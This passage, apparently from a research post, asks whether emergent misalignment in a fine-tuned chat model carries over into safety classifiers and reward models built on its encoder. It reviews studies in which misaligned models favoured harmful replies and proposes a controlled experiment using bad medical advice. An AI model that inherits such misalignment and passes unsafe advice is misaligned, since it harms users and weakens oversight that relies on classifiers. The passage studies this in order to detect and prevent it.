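The graders need clear rules for this, since many replies may be damaged. In some experiments, *Conditional misalignment* graded replies for alignment and coherence and also checked whether they were just code or a recipe, which the models had been fine-tuned to write. Because misalignment can depend on the prompt's format, testers should ask each question plainly and again in the format of the classifier's inputs. If they know what data the encoder's previous owner trained it on, they should also try the format of that data.

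If the encoder can no longer write sensible text, testers can compare the probabilities it assigns to fixed aligned and misaligned replies, as Haseeb and Tahir did. However, a badly damaged model's probabilities may mean little. The most useful baseline is the parent model after the same classifier training, because both encoders should then be similarly damaged.

Misaligned replies would show that the encoder still contains the character, though not that the character affects any labels. Clean replies would be weaker evidence that the character is gone, because the training may have disturbed the route to the language head but not the route to the classification head.

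### The missing experiment

Developers cannot use any of these tests to predict whether a misaligned chat model will make a bad classifier. The direct test would put identical new heads on a misaligned chat model and its normal counterpart and compare the results, but no one seems to have run it yet.

Puri and Prakash came closest, but their models became misaligned through training with the scalar head, not by inheriting the problem from a chat model. The results are still evidence against the idea that a narrow output protects a model. Training on preference labels alone spread the harm to new subjects. Nearly all of the change was in the encoder rather than the head, so a later head could inherit it.

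They also trained the underlying chat models on the same data and concluded that reward models are more vulnerable. For Llama, the chat models favoured the harmful reply in 54% to 71% of pairs, compared with at least 87% for the reward models. But they measured the chat models by the probability of each reply's text, which depends on style as well as content. The unaltered chat model favoured the harmful reply in 25% of pairs on this measure, so the figures for chat and reward models aren't directly comparable.

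Weckauff and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of their six misaligned models to tell each model's harmful replies from its harmless ones. Probes tested on the same model they were trained on had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.95, and probes also worked better than chance on every other model. A misaligned encoder can therefore still support a head that recognises harm. Without the same probe on the normal model, we can't tell whether misalignment made recognition worse.

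The experiment needs three versions of one chat model: the original, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and one fine-tuned on good answers to the same questions. The third is necessary because any narrow fine-tuning changes the hidden states, as Puri and Prakash's politeness training did. Haseeb and Tahir's three models would be a good start because they are small enough to be affordable and all of them commonly gave misaligned replies.

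Fine-tuning results also vary from run to run, so researchers should train each version several times. With three models of each version, the three misaligned ones would all rank at the top or all at the bottom by chance 10% of the time. With four of each, this falls to about 3%.

Each copy would then do two tasks with correct labels. The neutral task could be sorting news by topic, and the value-laden task could be deciding whether a piece of advice is safe to show a user. The advice should cover medicine and several less related subjects, since misalignment tends to weaken as subjects get further from the training data. Researchers would train identical heads on frozen encoders (design A) and on encoders that learn with the head (design B). They would test design C before and after training on the labels. Domingues and colleagues have built a version of their benchmark for design C's format,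 in which a model chooses between an aligned and a misaligned reply by letter, but they haven't published results from it. Design D would write a verdict with an explanation, and the researchers would also ask it the usual open questions.

| Result for the misaligned version, compared with both others | What it would support |
|---|---|
| D writes harmful replies, but the labels from A, B and C match on both tasks | Escape |
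| A and B pass more unsafe advice but sort news equally well | Inheritance |
| A passes more unsafe advice, but B does not | Inheritance that full fine-tuning can remove |
| Only C passes more unsafe advice | Inheritance that depends on the language head |
| All designs make more mistakes of every kind on both tasks | General damage from fine-tuning |
| D writes no harmful replies | Nothing, because the misalignment may not have survived the fine-tuning |

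To support escape, the researchers could decide beforehand that a difference of up to 2 percentage points is acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. At error rates of about 10%, this also takes nearly 3,900 independent cases per model. Failing to find a significant difference would not be enough, since a small test could miss a real one.

Developers should also vary the amount of labelled data, perhaps from 100 examples to 10,000. In Christian and colleagues' reward models, the inherited difference shrank as the training data grew. If a misaligned encoder passed too much unsafe advice after 100 labels but not after 10,000, developers would know roughly how much data they need to correct it. They would still have to check subjects that the labels don't cover.
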